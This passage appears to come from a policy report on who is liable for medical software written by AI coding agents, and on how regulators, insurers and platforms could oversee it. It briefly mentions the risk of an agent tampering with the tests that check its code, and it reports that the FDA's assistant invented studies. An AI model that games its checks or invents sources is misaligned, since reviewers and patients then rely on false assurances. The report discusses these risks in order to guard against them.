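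Each of several defendants can be liable for the whole sum. Bird & Bird's *Liability of Healthcare AI Providers in the EU* gives the example of an ultrasound device with a faulty AI model from another company. An injured patient can claim the full amount from the device's manufacturer, which may then try to recover the money from the model's developer.

It is much less clear whether a clinic could recover money from a coding-agent company in the same way. A component can be intangible, so the clinic might argue that the company supplied a defective component in the form of code. But a component's maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the instructions it received, and a vague prompt could count as such an instruction. The recitals also treat "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product. However, the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under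 the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) distinguishes information that software displays from information it generates, and would let people claim for harm caused by generated information. In its example, an AI system invents a skin remedy with a dangerous application time. The institute is an independent research body whose earlier proposals influenced the directive, but its reading doesn't bind courts, and its example doesn't involve code. The patient's argument is therefore reasonable but far from certain to succeed.

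### Software that a hospital builds for itself

The directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. The directive also applies when someone first uses a product in a commercial activity without having sold it. The recitals give medical devices as an example and add that providing a publicly funded service still counts as commercial activity. A hospital that builds its own dose app therefore appears to be the manufacturer, whether it is private or public.

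In 2001, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Veedfald* that product liability applied to a defective fluid for flushing a donated kidney, even though nobody had sold the fluid. One Danish hospital had made it, and another run by the same authority had used it. The European Law Institute thinks the same reasoning could make a service provider liable for software it developed itself.

The directive excludes services, including medical treatment. A bottle of fluid is easy to separate from the operation in which a surgeon uses it, but software can be so closely tied to the care that a court may refuse to judge it separately. The institute considers this an open question for the Court of Justice. An insulin calculator seems separate enough for the directive to cover it, because it is a distinct tool that gives a number before anyone treats the patient.

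The clinic's position would be worse if patients used the app at home. The institute suggests asking who chooses the software, who decides when to run it, who enters the data and who first checks the result. In the invented case, staff do all four, but with a home app the patient does. The institute considers a similar app that checks photographs for skin cancer plainly a product.

### Which countries are ready

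EU member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws through which the directive takes effect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

Slovakia has since passed its law, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) tells German consumers that the new rules cover apps from 9 December. In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic,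 Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if parliament passes it late.

If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, patients' options would depend on who treated them. They can often rely on the directive's clear provisions against the state, which may include a public hospital, but they generally can't enforce it against a private clinic. Until the new law arrives, a private clinic's patients would have to use older national rules, which may not treat software as a product.

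The European Commission also formally withdrew a companion law in October 2025 because the Parliament and the member states could not agree on it. The law would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. A year later, lawmakers were split over whether to revive AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Is software a product in the United States?

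Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and there is no single answer on whether software counts as a product. An influential 1998 summary of the law defines a product as tangible property but lets courts treat other things as products if they are similar enough. The European Law Institute observes that courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

Older cases suggest how a court might view a dose calculator. Courts held publishers of faulty aeronautical charts strictly liable because pilots use a chart as a tool, like a compass. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom encyclopedia as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms, because their complaint concerned the book's ideas. It suggested that software might be more like a chart when it fails to produce its intended result. A dose calculator that multiplies by the wrong weight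 fits that description well.

The recent rulings concern chatbots and social media. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the app's design but not over the ideas its chatbot expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeal court ruled on the question. A Los Angeles jury has since found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn users. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. These cases show courts becoming more willing to examine software design, but they all involve mass-market products, most of which ran AI models, and none of the cases depended on who wrote the code.

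A patient harmed by a clinic's own app has a harder case. US courts have mostly refused to hold hospitals strictly liable for products they use in treatment, because hospitals sell care rather than the products. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that a risk score for bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because nobody distributed it commercially. The patient in the invented case would therefore probably have to prove negligence or malpractice in the United States, but might not have to in the EU.

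FDA clearance gives a maker limited protection from lawsuits. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block claims under state law, because the 510(k) review tests equivalence to an existing device more than safety. In 2008 it held that approval under the much stricter process for the riskiest devices does block state-law claims that would impose requirements different from the FDA's. A maker can still show a jury its 510(k) clearance as evidence of care, but a clinic that built its own app under the practitioner exemption has no clearance to present.

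California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law seems broad enough to cover a clinic that built an app with a coding agent, even if the app itself contains no AI. But it doesn't create strict liability. A patient must still prove the claim, and the clinic may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. In 2024, Utah adopted a similar but narrower rule for consumer protection violations.

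Congress may override some of this. The European Law Institute lists two federal proposals on liability for flaws in AI systems, one introduced in the Senate in September 2025 and one circulated in March 2026, but it doubts that either will survive.

### What the coding companies and insurers leave uncovered

The companies that sell coding agents put responsibility for the output on the user. In their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic told customers to check whether output suited their purpose, including by human review where appropriate, and gave no warranty that the service would be accurate. They also capped their liability at $100 or the fees from recent months, whichever was higher, for individual subscribers, and generally at a year's fees for business customers. A clinic that had paid $2,400 over the past year and owed a patient $1 million could therefore recover at most $2,400 under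 its contract.

Both companies promised to defend business customers against claims that the output infringed someone's copyright, but that promise doesn't cover a claim over a patient's overdose. The liability caps don't bind the patient, who never agreed to them, so the patient can sue the coding-agent company directly if a court accepts the claim.

Insurance might fill the gap, but a doctor's or clinic's existing policies may not cover the app. A doctor's malpractice policy covers professional services and may not cover supplying software to others. A clinic's general liability policy usually excludes professional services. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for injuries arising from generative AI. Verisk, whose policy wording much of the industry uses, wrote these exclusions. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional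 and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

Those exclusions could apply to software that generative AI wrote even if the software runs no AI, a case their drafters may not have considered. The insulin app runs no AI model, but generative AI wrote the faulty code, so an insurer could argue that the injury arose from generative AI. Courts usually interpret exclusions narrowly, which favours the clinic, but many also read "arising out of" broadly. Before anyone uses the app, a clinic would do better to ask its insurer in writing whether the exclusion applies.

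Other insurers also sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla, a specialist firm, began offering similar cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. These policies were designed for products that run AI models and may not fit an ordinary calculator built with AI. In Europe, Reed Smith advises companies to recheck their product, cyber and professional policies against the directive. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release for German insurance brokers, also warns of gaps in existing business policies, though brokers have an interest in selling new ones.

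### Makers who are too poor to pay

Even perfect liability rules can't make people pay money they don't have. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell argued that this leaves victims without compensation and also makes injuries more likely, because people with little to lose have less reason to be careful.

Suppose an app has a 1% chance of causing $5 million of harm, which is an expected loss of $50,000. A $10,000 safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying from society's point of view. But a firm with $50,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $500. If it cares only about money, it will skip the safeguard.

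If *p* is the probability of harm, *H* the size of the harm and *A* the firm's assets, a safeguard that removes the risk is worth its cost *c* to society when *c* < *pH*, but to the firm only when *c* is below *p* times the smaller of *A* and *H*.

| Firm's assets | What it expects to pay without the safeguard | Does a $10,000 safeguard pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $500 | No |
| $500,000 | $5,000 | No |
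| $1 million | $10,000 | Breaks even |
| $5 million | $50,000 | Yes |

Strict liability can make this worse. Suppose a $10,000 safeguard only halves the risk but still prevents $25,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for any remaining accidents, so the safeguard saves it only 0.5% of its assets and is worth buying only if those assets are at least $2 million. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the safeguard saves it 1% of its assets, and $1 million is enough. But negligence has this advantage only if courts notice that the safeguard was missing, which is much harder when nobody has read the code.

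Coding agents probably make the problem worse because they let people with very little money release software that can do great harm. Medical software used to cost so much to build that its maker usually had investors with something to lose. The builder who spent $2,800 on 21 health-data projects needed no investors.

The calculation leaves out other reasons to be careful. Most people don't want to hurt patients. Doctors can also lose their licence, and they usually have savings and malpractice insurance. The problem is therefore much more serious for a two-person start-up operating as a limited company than for a clinic that builds its own tools.

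### Compulsory insurance, minimum capital and platform liability

**Compulsory insurance** would give patients a fund to claim from and could restore the firm's incentive to be careful. If an insurer charges about $50,000 for the app without the safeguard and very little with it, the firm will spend $10,000 on the safeguard. But if the insurer can't tell whether an app has the safeguard, it will charge everyone the same, and the firm will again have no reason to buy it. Checking is difficult when an agent changes the software every week, so an insurer might require a fixed set of tests for each release.

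EU medical device law already imposes a weak form of a duty to insure. Manufacturers must have enough financial cover for claims, in proportion to the device's risk and the firm's size. Because the requirement depends on size, it is weaker for small firms, which are the ones Shavell worried about. It also doesn't apply to devices that hospitals make for their own use. Any duty to insure would act as a ban if insurers refused to sell cover, which is a real possibility while AI exclusions are spreading.

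**Minimum capital** is simpler to enforce than insurance. In the example, a firm that had to keep $1 million would have just enough to lose to make the safeguard worth buying. But a harmed patient could still be $4 million short, and the rule would exclude founders without the capital, however careful they were. Two engineers who had tested every line of a dose calculator couldn't sell it, while a rich company could sell a worse one. Insurance is fairer because its price can reflect how safe the product is.

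**Platform liability** would move the cost to companies that can pay. The EU directive does this only in narrow circumstances. A platform that sells products to consumers is liable if it makes a product look like its own, or like one from a trader under its control, and then fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of the patient's request. A platform that only hosts the clinic's app wouldn't be liable under this rule.

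A broader rule would make hosting and coding-agent companies pay whenever the maker can't. That would give them a reason to demand tests before a health app goes live, and they can spread the cost over millions of users. However, a platform can't easily tell an insulin calculator from a football app without inspecting private projects. It might ban all health tools, including harmless ones, and a determined maker could switch to a free model and a rented server. It makes more sense to hold platforms liable for what they control, such as unsafe default settings and faulty login templates.

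The directive also lets countries set up funds to compensate victims when the defendant is insolvent, preferably without using public money. Wolf Theiss reports that Slovakia has not used this option in its new law. A fund would help the patient with brain damage, but if every maker pays the same contribution, it would give them no added reason to prevent another overdose.

Compulsory insurance seems the best of these remedies for tools that influence treatment and are used outside the practice that built them. An insurer that might owe $5 million has a strong reason to examine the software and can refuse to cover it, so it could partly replace the outside reviewer that small teams lack. For tools that a clinic builds for its own use, extending its existing malpractice cover would be cheaper, provided the clinic tells its insurer about them.

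## Whether regulators can keep up with the number and speed of new tools

Compensation and insurance mostly take effect after a tool has hurt someone. Regulators try to stop harmful tools earlier, but they designed their procedures when a medical program took months or years to write. A doctor can now build one in a weekend and change it every evening.

### How much software the FDA can review

Innolitics counted a record 390 stand-alone medical software products cleared by the FDA in 2025. That is about three every two working days. The agency doesn't publish a directly comparable figure. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. That total includes scanners and other hardware, so it is consistent with Innolitics' figure of 963 AI-enabled software products but doesn't confirm it.

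The number of devices the FDA clears doesn't show how many it could review. It clears roughly 3,000 devices of all kinds a year through the 510(k) route. Its agreement with industry sets a goal of deciding nearly all 510(k) submissions within 90 days, not counting the time makers spend answering questions, and within 112 days on average including that time. More submissions would bring in more money, because makers paid about $26,000 per 510(k) in fiscal year 2026, or a quarter of that if they were small businesses. But new reviewers take time to recruit and train. In early 2025 the FDA dismissed some device reviewers and asked many of them back within days. The government then cut about 3,500 FDA jobs that spring, though it said reviewers would keep theirs. The most relevant staffing figure here is the number of reviewers who specialise in software, which the agency doesn't routinely publish.

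RedAccess found 380,000 public assets on four vibe-coding and hosting platforms. If 1% of them were medical devices, a share chosen only for illustration, that would be 3,800, about ten times the number of software clearances in 2025 and more than the number of devices of all kinds that the FDA clears in a year. Many of the 3,800 would be abandoned demos or tools too simple to need review, but the scan also missed private tools. There is no figure for how many AI-built tools in real use legally need a review. Researchers could start to estimate it by classifying a random sample of 1,000 of the assets. If ten were medical devices, the total among the 380,000 would probably be between 1,800 and 7,000.

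Most builders of vibe-coded devices have presumably never applied to the FDA, so their tools go unreviewed instead of joining a queue of thousands. Faster reviews alone wouldn't fix that, because a reform also has to reach people who don't know they need permission.

### Approving the firm instead of the product

In 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Pre-Cert to test whether it could vet software companies instead of reviewing every product. Nine firms joined, including Apple, Samsung and Tidepool, a non-profit that makes diabetes software. The FDA would examine how a company handled matters such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. An approved company could then release low-risk software without a review and riskier software after a shorter one, provided it shared data on how its products performed.

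The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that the approach needed a new law. Existing law still required every device to go through one of the ordinary routes, so the agency could try the new method only alongside them and on few products. Several senators had already questioned whether the agency had the power to go further.

Even with a new law, this approach would do little about the builders who worry people most. Two founders with a coding agent have no track record to examine. An established company's record may be little help in judging its next product if agents have since taken over most of the programming.

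Vetting hospitals looks more promising. If a hospital's staff build 50 tools a year, one inspection of how the hospital registers, tests and corrects them could cover all 50. The EU already requires something similar of hospitals that make their own devices, which must work under a quality system.

### UpDoc and changes approved in advance

A program that changes every week has 52 versions a year. Suppose five of those changes could significantly affect safety and each needs a new 510(k). If each review took 85 days and the maker had to wait for one to finish before starting the next, clearing that year's five changes would take 425 days.

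A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The maker describes future changes and how it will test them in its first submission, and the FDA reviews the plan with the product. The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, and Congress gave them a firm legal basis in December 2022. The law isn't limited to products that run AI models, so the maker of a calculator that was built with AI but doesn't run a model could propose a plan too.

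The FDA received the submission for UpDoc, the insulin product mentioned earlier, on 29 September 2025 and cleared it on 23 December, 85 days later. The clearance is narrow. UpDoc is available only on prescription, for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice, text or a connected meter, and the software applies the clinician's rule. According to FDA (2025), if the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

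UpDoc's developer announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared the software. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that the company describes UpDoc as the first medical device software with a patient-facing language model. However, the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. The company is probably referring to the part of UpDoc that talks to patients, whereas the FDA cleared UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*.

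FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The agency relied on UpDoc's similarity to an older insulin product, on usability studies with patients and clinicians, and on the software documentation. The change plan covers six categories, and some of the changes are far from cosmetic:

- raising or lowering the maximum insulin dose that a clinician can set
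- adding new insulins and features for mealtime doses
- taking glucose readings from new sources
- translating the app into languages such as Spanish and Mandarin

Every change must pass all the automated tests, and clinical experts must review it. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no errors in unit conversion. The dose calculation must still always give the same dose for the same inputs. If UpDoc departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, it needs a new clearance.

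These conditions would suit AI-built software. An agent could translate the screens overnight, and the tests would show whether the doses had changed. But the maker has to keep the agent from accessing the tests. The maker also has to foresee the changes it will make, so a plan that let an agent rewrite anything as long as the tests passed would probably be too vague for the FDA. The 425 days in the example could shrink to a few weeks of testing, but only for a maker that had applied in the first place.

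### Supervised trials

Some regulators let a few firms try new products under supervision. Britain's medical device regulator opened its AI Airlock in 2024 for products that run AI models. It accepted a handful of products in the first phase and seven in the second. Each company brings a regulatory problem, such as how to detect that a model is getting worse, and works on it with the regulator and health service experts, often using simulated cases. The regulator publishes what it learns, but taking part doesn't give a company permission to sell its product.

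The Airlock is meant to produce lessons that spread to other firms. If they do, it would be unfair to criticise it for needing 543 rounds to cover the 3,800 hypothetical devices at seven products a round. A trial of software that is built by AI but contains no AI model could also produce useful lessons. For example, five hospitals could each use an agent to build the same tool, and the organisers could record which checks found the faults.

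The US version, the FDA's TEMPO pilot, goes further by exempting participants from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect data on real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Such a trial can produce evidence that a laboratory test can't, but its safety depends on someone noticing harm quickly and having the authority to stop it.

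Supervised trials also exist outside medicine. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms test new financial products with real customers since 2016, and Utah's Supreme Court opened a similar scheme for legal services in 2020. All these schemes select only from volunteers, and the practice Brunner wrote about, whose patient records anyone could change, is unlikely to have volunteered.

### AI-assisted review inside agencies

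Regulators can use AI themselves. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an assistant called Elsa, which summarises reports of side effects, compares product labels and helps with other reading and writing. In July, current and former FDA employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies. Newer models do this less often, but a reviewer still needs to check any fact that affects a decision.

Summarising submissions may not be the most valuable use of the FDA's assistant. Innolitics points out that the FDA sees only a product's documents, risk file and test evidence, never its code. If a coding agent writes those documents and the FDA's assistant summarises them, a polished account of a faulty program could get through both drafting and review without anyone running the program.

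An agency could learn more by asking for a working copy and having AI agents attack it. At the speed of the agents in the audit by Deng and colleagues, examining 3,800 applications would take about 2,500 hours of computing time, or roughly a day on 100 computers. Human reviewers would then face a backlog. At the rate in that audit, the agents would report about 40,000 possible flaws, and people would have to check them to find the roughly 56% they could confirm.

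An audit of this kind is also far better at finding security flaws than clinical ones. To catch a dosing error, for example, the agents would need a correct dosing rule to compare the program with. But automated audits are one of the few proposals that could reach builders who never apply, because a regulator can run them on any public application it has legal permission to test.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

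On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains 26 questions for the public. It covers devices that contain generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises patients, rather than devices whose code an AI wrote, but several of its ideas would work for any software. The FDA stresses that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, and leaves open whether the ideas fit the agency's existing legal powers.

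The FDA would place each function on two risk axes, based on how far it acts by itself and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis. The insulin examples below are invented.

| Position | What an insulin product at this position might do |
|---|---|
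| Informational, non-directive | Show that the patient's morning glucose has been rising |
| Informational, action-directing | Tell the patient to take 18 units tonight |
| Action-taking, supervised by a clinician | Prepare a new prescription for a doctor to approve |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Change the prescription without asking anyone |

A tool's risk can depend more on the consequences of its output than on its degree of autonomy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) relays the FDA's examples: advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on adjusting background insulin is high-risk, even though both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive.

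**Competency.** A device that accepts any question has too many possible inputs to test. The FDA therefore suggests assessing it somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, an idea that RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* traces to several earlier studies. The maker would first run the finished device, not the underlying model alone, through standard tests of up to ten abilities. These include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use and handling doses and units correctly. Clinical confirmation would follow, in one of five forms:

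1. The maker runs the device on past patients' data.
2. The device runs in shadow mode, where staff don't see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. The maker carries out a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the two stages amount to verification and validation under new names. She also thinks the FDA has skipped an earlier step, because it doesn't discuss how makers should write the requirements that would determine the pass mark.

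After release, the maker might monitor the tool by repeating the standard tests, having clinicians review samples of real conversations and watching for declining performance. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for this monitoring.

### What people told the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that it drew more than 500 comments with competing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them, arguing that two makers may otherwise classify similar products differently. It also opposes treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it, and prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency".

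Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups of healthcare providers want technology companies held responsible for how generative AI devices perform, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That is reasonable when a hospital buys a product, but it doesn't help a doctor who vibe-codes one, because the doctor is then the developer.

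Rules are unlikely to come soon. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, a plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. The firm also says the FDA hasn't explained how positions on the axes correspond to the three legal classes of device, or how much evidence each position would require.

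### Which ideas suit software that AI wrote

The two axes apply unchanged to AI-built software because they depend on what a product does. An AI-built calculator that shows patients what insulin dose to take has the same position on both axes as a chatbot that does so.

Standard tests would work even better for ordinary software than for chatbots, because a dose calculator has a right answer for each input, while experts may disagree about a chatbot's reply. A medical society could write 3,000 cases for insulin dosing, including blank fields, pounds entered as kilograms and two patients in a row, and run any maker's calculator against them in minutes. A solo GP could use such a service as easily as a large company could. The society would have to keep the cases hidden from coding agents. The FDA is already considering a role for independent organisations in benchmarking, according to Arnold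 & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA's concern about outside models applies less well to AI-built software that has no AI model inside. If a chatbot calls a company's language model over the internet, an update to that model can change the chatbot's advice the same day. A finished calculator of this kind doesn't change when Anthropic updates Claude. The new model matters only when someone next asks it to edit the code, and the maker can then rerun the tests.

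The agency also suggests that model developers could file confidential information about their models for device makers to refer to. A coding-agent company could do the same, but the file would be of limited use because someone would still have to check each program the agent wrote.

### Watching products after release

Suppose an insulin app gives a harmful dose once in 1,000 uses, staff report one in ten of these cases, and the regulator recognises a pattern after three reports. By then the app will have harmed about 30 patients in 30,000 uses. A test on 3,000 representative cases before release would have had a 95% chance of revealing the fault without harming anyone.

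Monitoring is more valuable for faults that no tester could have foreseen, such as doctors coming to treat the order of a list as a ranking of urgency. Reports of these faults need to contain the right information. The American Hospital Association (AHA) has told the FDA that the agency's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, which makes a gradual decline in performance hard to record. Fields for the software version and how the maker produced the code would also help investigators connect faults in AI-built tools.

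It is unclear who should monitor AI devices. More than 100 people and organisations answered an earlier FDA request about monitoring them, MedTech Dive reports. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the outlet that vendors should make sure their products keep working well but that this is "not always happening".

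For small AI-built tools, the bigger obstacle is that regulators can't monitor products they don't know about. The FDA's exemption for practitioners adds to this problem. A free, one-page registration for any exempt tool that affects treatment would give the agency the missing count of tools and someone to contact when a fault appears in a widely used library or template.

### Duties on coding and hosting platforms

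Platforms deal with builders whom regulators never meet. A rule that new applications stay private until their owner chooses to publish them would cost little, need no reviewers, and address the public-by-default settings that RedAccess found. Before publication, the platform could also test whether a visitor who isn't logged in can read the database, and warn the owner in plain words if so.

Such a rule wouldn't prevent every leak. Some owners will click through the warning, and the test wouldn't detect whether one logged-in patient can see another's data. A private application can also still give the wrong dose. A platform could ask whether a project will affect anyone's treatment and, if so, direct the builder to the medical device rules. Builders may answer carelessly, but the question would at least introduce those rules to some doctors who had never heard of them.

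The EU has made secure settings a legal duty for many products. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected hardware sold in the EU, and it takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties apply |

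A maker has 24 hours to send a first warning of an exploited vulnerability and 72 hours to send a fuller report. From December 2027, products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Makers must also list the components they use and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Two founders who built a savings app in a weekend may find the five years of updates the hardest requirement to meet.

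Most makers can assess their own products, so the act doesn't create a long queue for approval. But it has gaps that affect the kinds of software clinicians build. It excludes medical devices, which have their own security rules, and tools that a hospital makes only for itself. It also generally excludes websites and online services that aren't part of a product, though it covers downloaded apps and the servers they depend on. Many vibe-coded tools are web pages, so their builders may have no obligations under the act.

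### The EU AI Act's timetable for medical products

The EU's AI Act sets duties according to what a product contains. A medical device that runs an AI model is generally "high-risk" if a notified body has to review it. Its maker will then have to meet requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2027, but in 2026 the EU's lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. A separate proposal from December 2025, which the Parliament and member states are still considering, would remove most of the act's direct duties from medical devices and leave AI in those devices mainly to device law.

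An insulin calculator that contains no AI model falls outside these AI Act requirements, even if an agent wrote all its code, so the delay does not affect it. The Medical Device Regulation already applies in full, and the builder has to comply with it now rather than wait for the AI Act.

### Do lighter entry rules help or harm patients?

Innolitics wants the FDA to require most evidence after a product's release instead of before it. It argues that a premarket study covers one version of the product in one group of people, months before launch. The study can also bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues as the product and its patients change, so the regulator may end up with more evidence. Unclear rules also cause problems. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that companies are keeping to uses outside FDA regulation because "no one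 really wants to be the guinea pig".

The objection is that patients become the test subjects instead. People in a clinical trial agree to take part and researchers record what happens to them, whereas patients at a clinic that has just started using a new app usually don't know about it, and often nobody records how it affects them.

Whether tools should be reviewed before release depends on how many are bad and how long the bad ones go unnoticed. As a rough example, suppose a good tool prevents 20 hospital admissions a month, a bad one causes 50, and a six-month review tells them apart without error. Without the review, each good tool prevents 120 admissions in those six months, while each bad tool causes 300 if monitoring catches it after six months. Skipping the review then prevents more admissions than it causes as long as fewer than 29% of the tools are bad. If bad tools go unnoticed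 for two years, each causes 1,200 admissions, and the limit falls to 9%.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of harmful tools. But the comparison suggests that lighter entry requirements are defensible only when monitoring is fast and already working. Lenz reports that the FDA has offered, in its guidance on other devices, to accept later evidence in place of earlier evidence, but has been reluctant to do so in practice. That caution seems right for software that influences doses, because nobody can undo an insulin overdose. A scheduling tool's errors are usually visible and easy to undo, and a bank can refund a wrong payment if it finds the mistake in time.

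Monitoring also takes longer to detect faults in tools with few users. A company whose product handles 30,000 doses a week could detect a one-in-1,000 fault within days if it compared each dose with the correct one. A single clinic would need years to handle that many doses, and an agent may have rewritten the app many times by then. For a tool used by one clinic, monitoring can't replace running a few thousand test cases before any patient is dosed.
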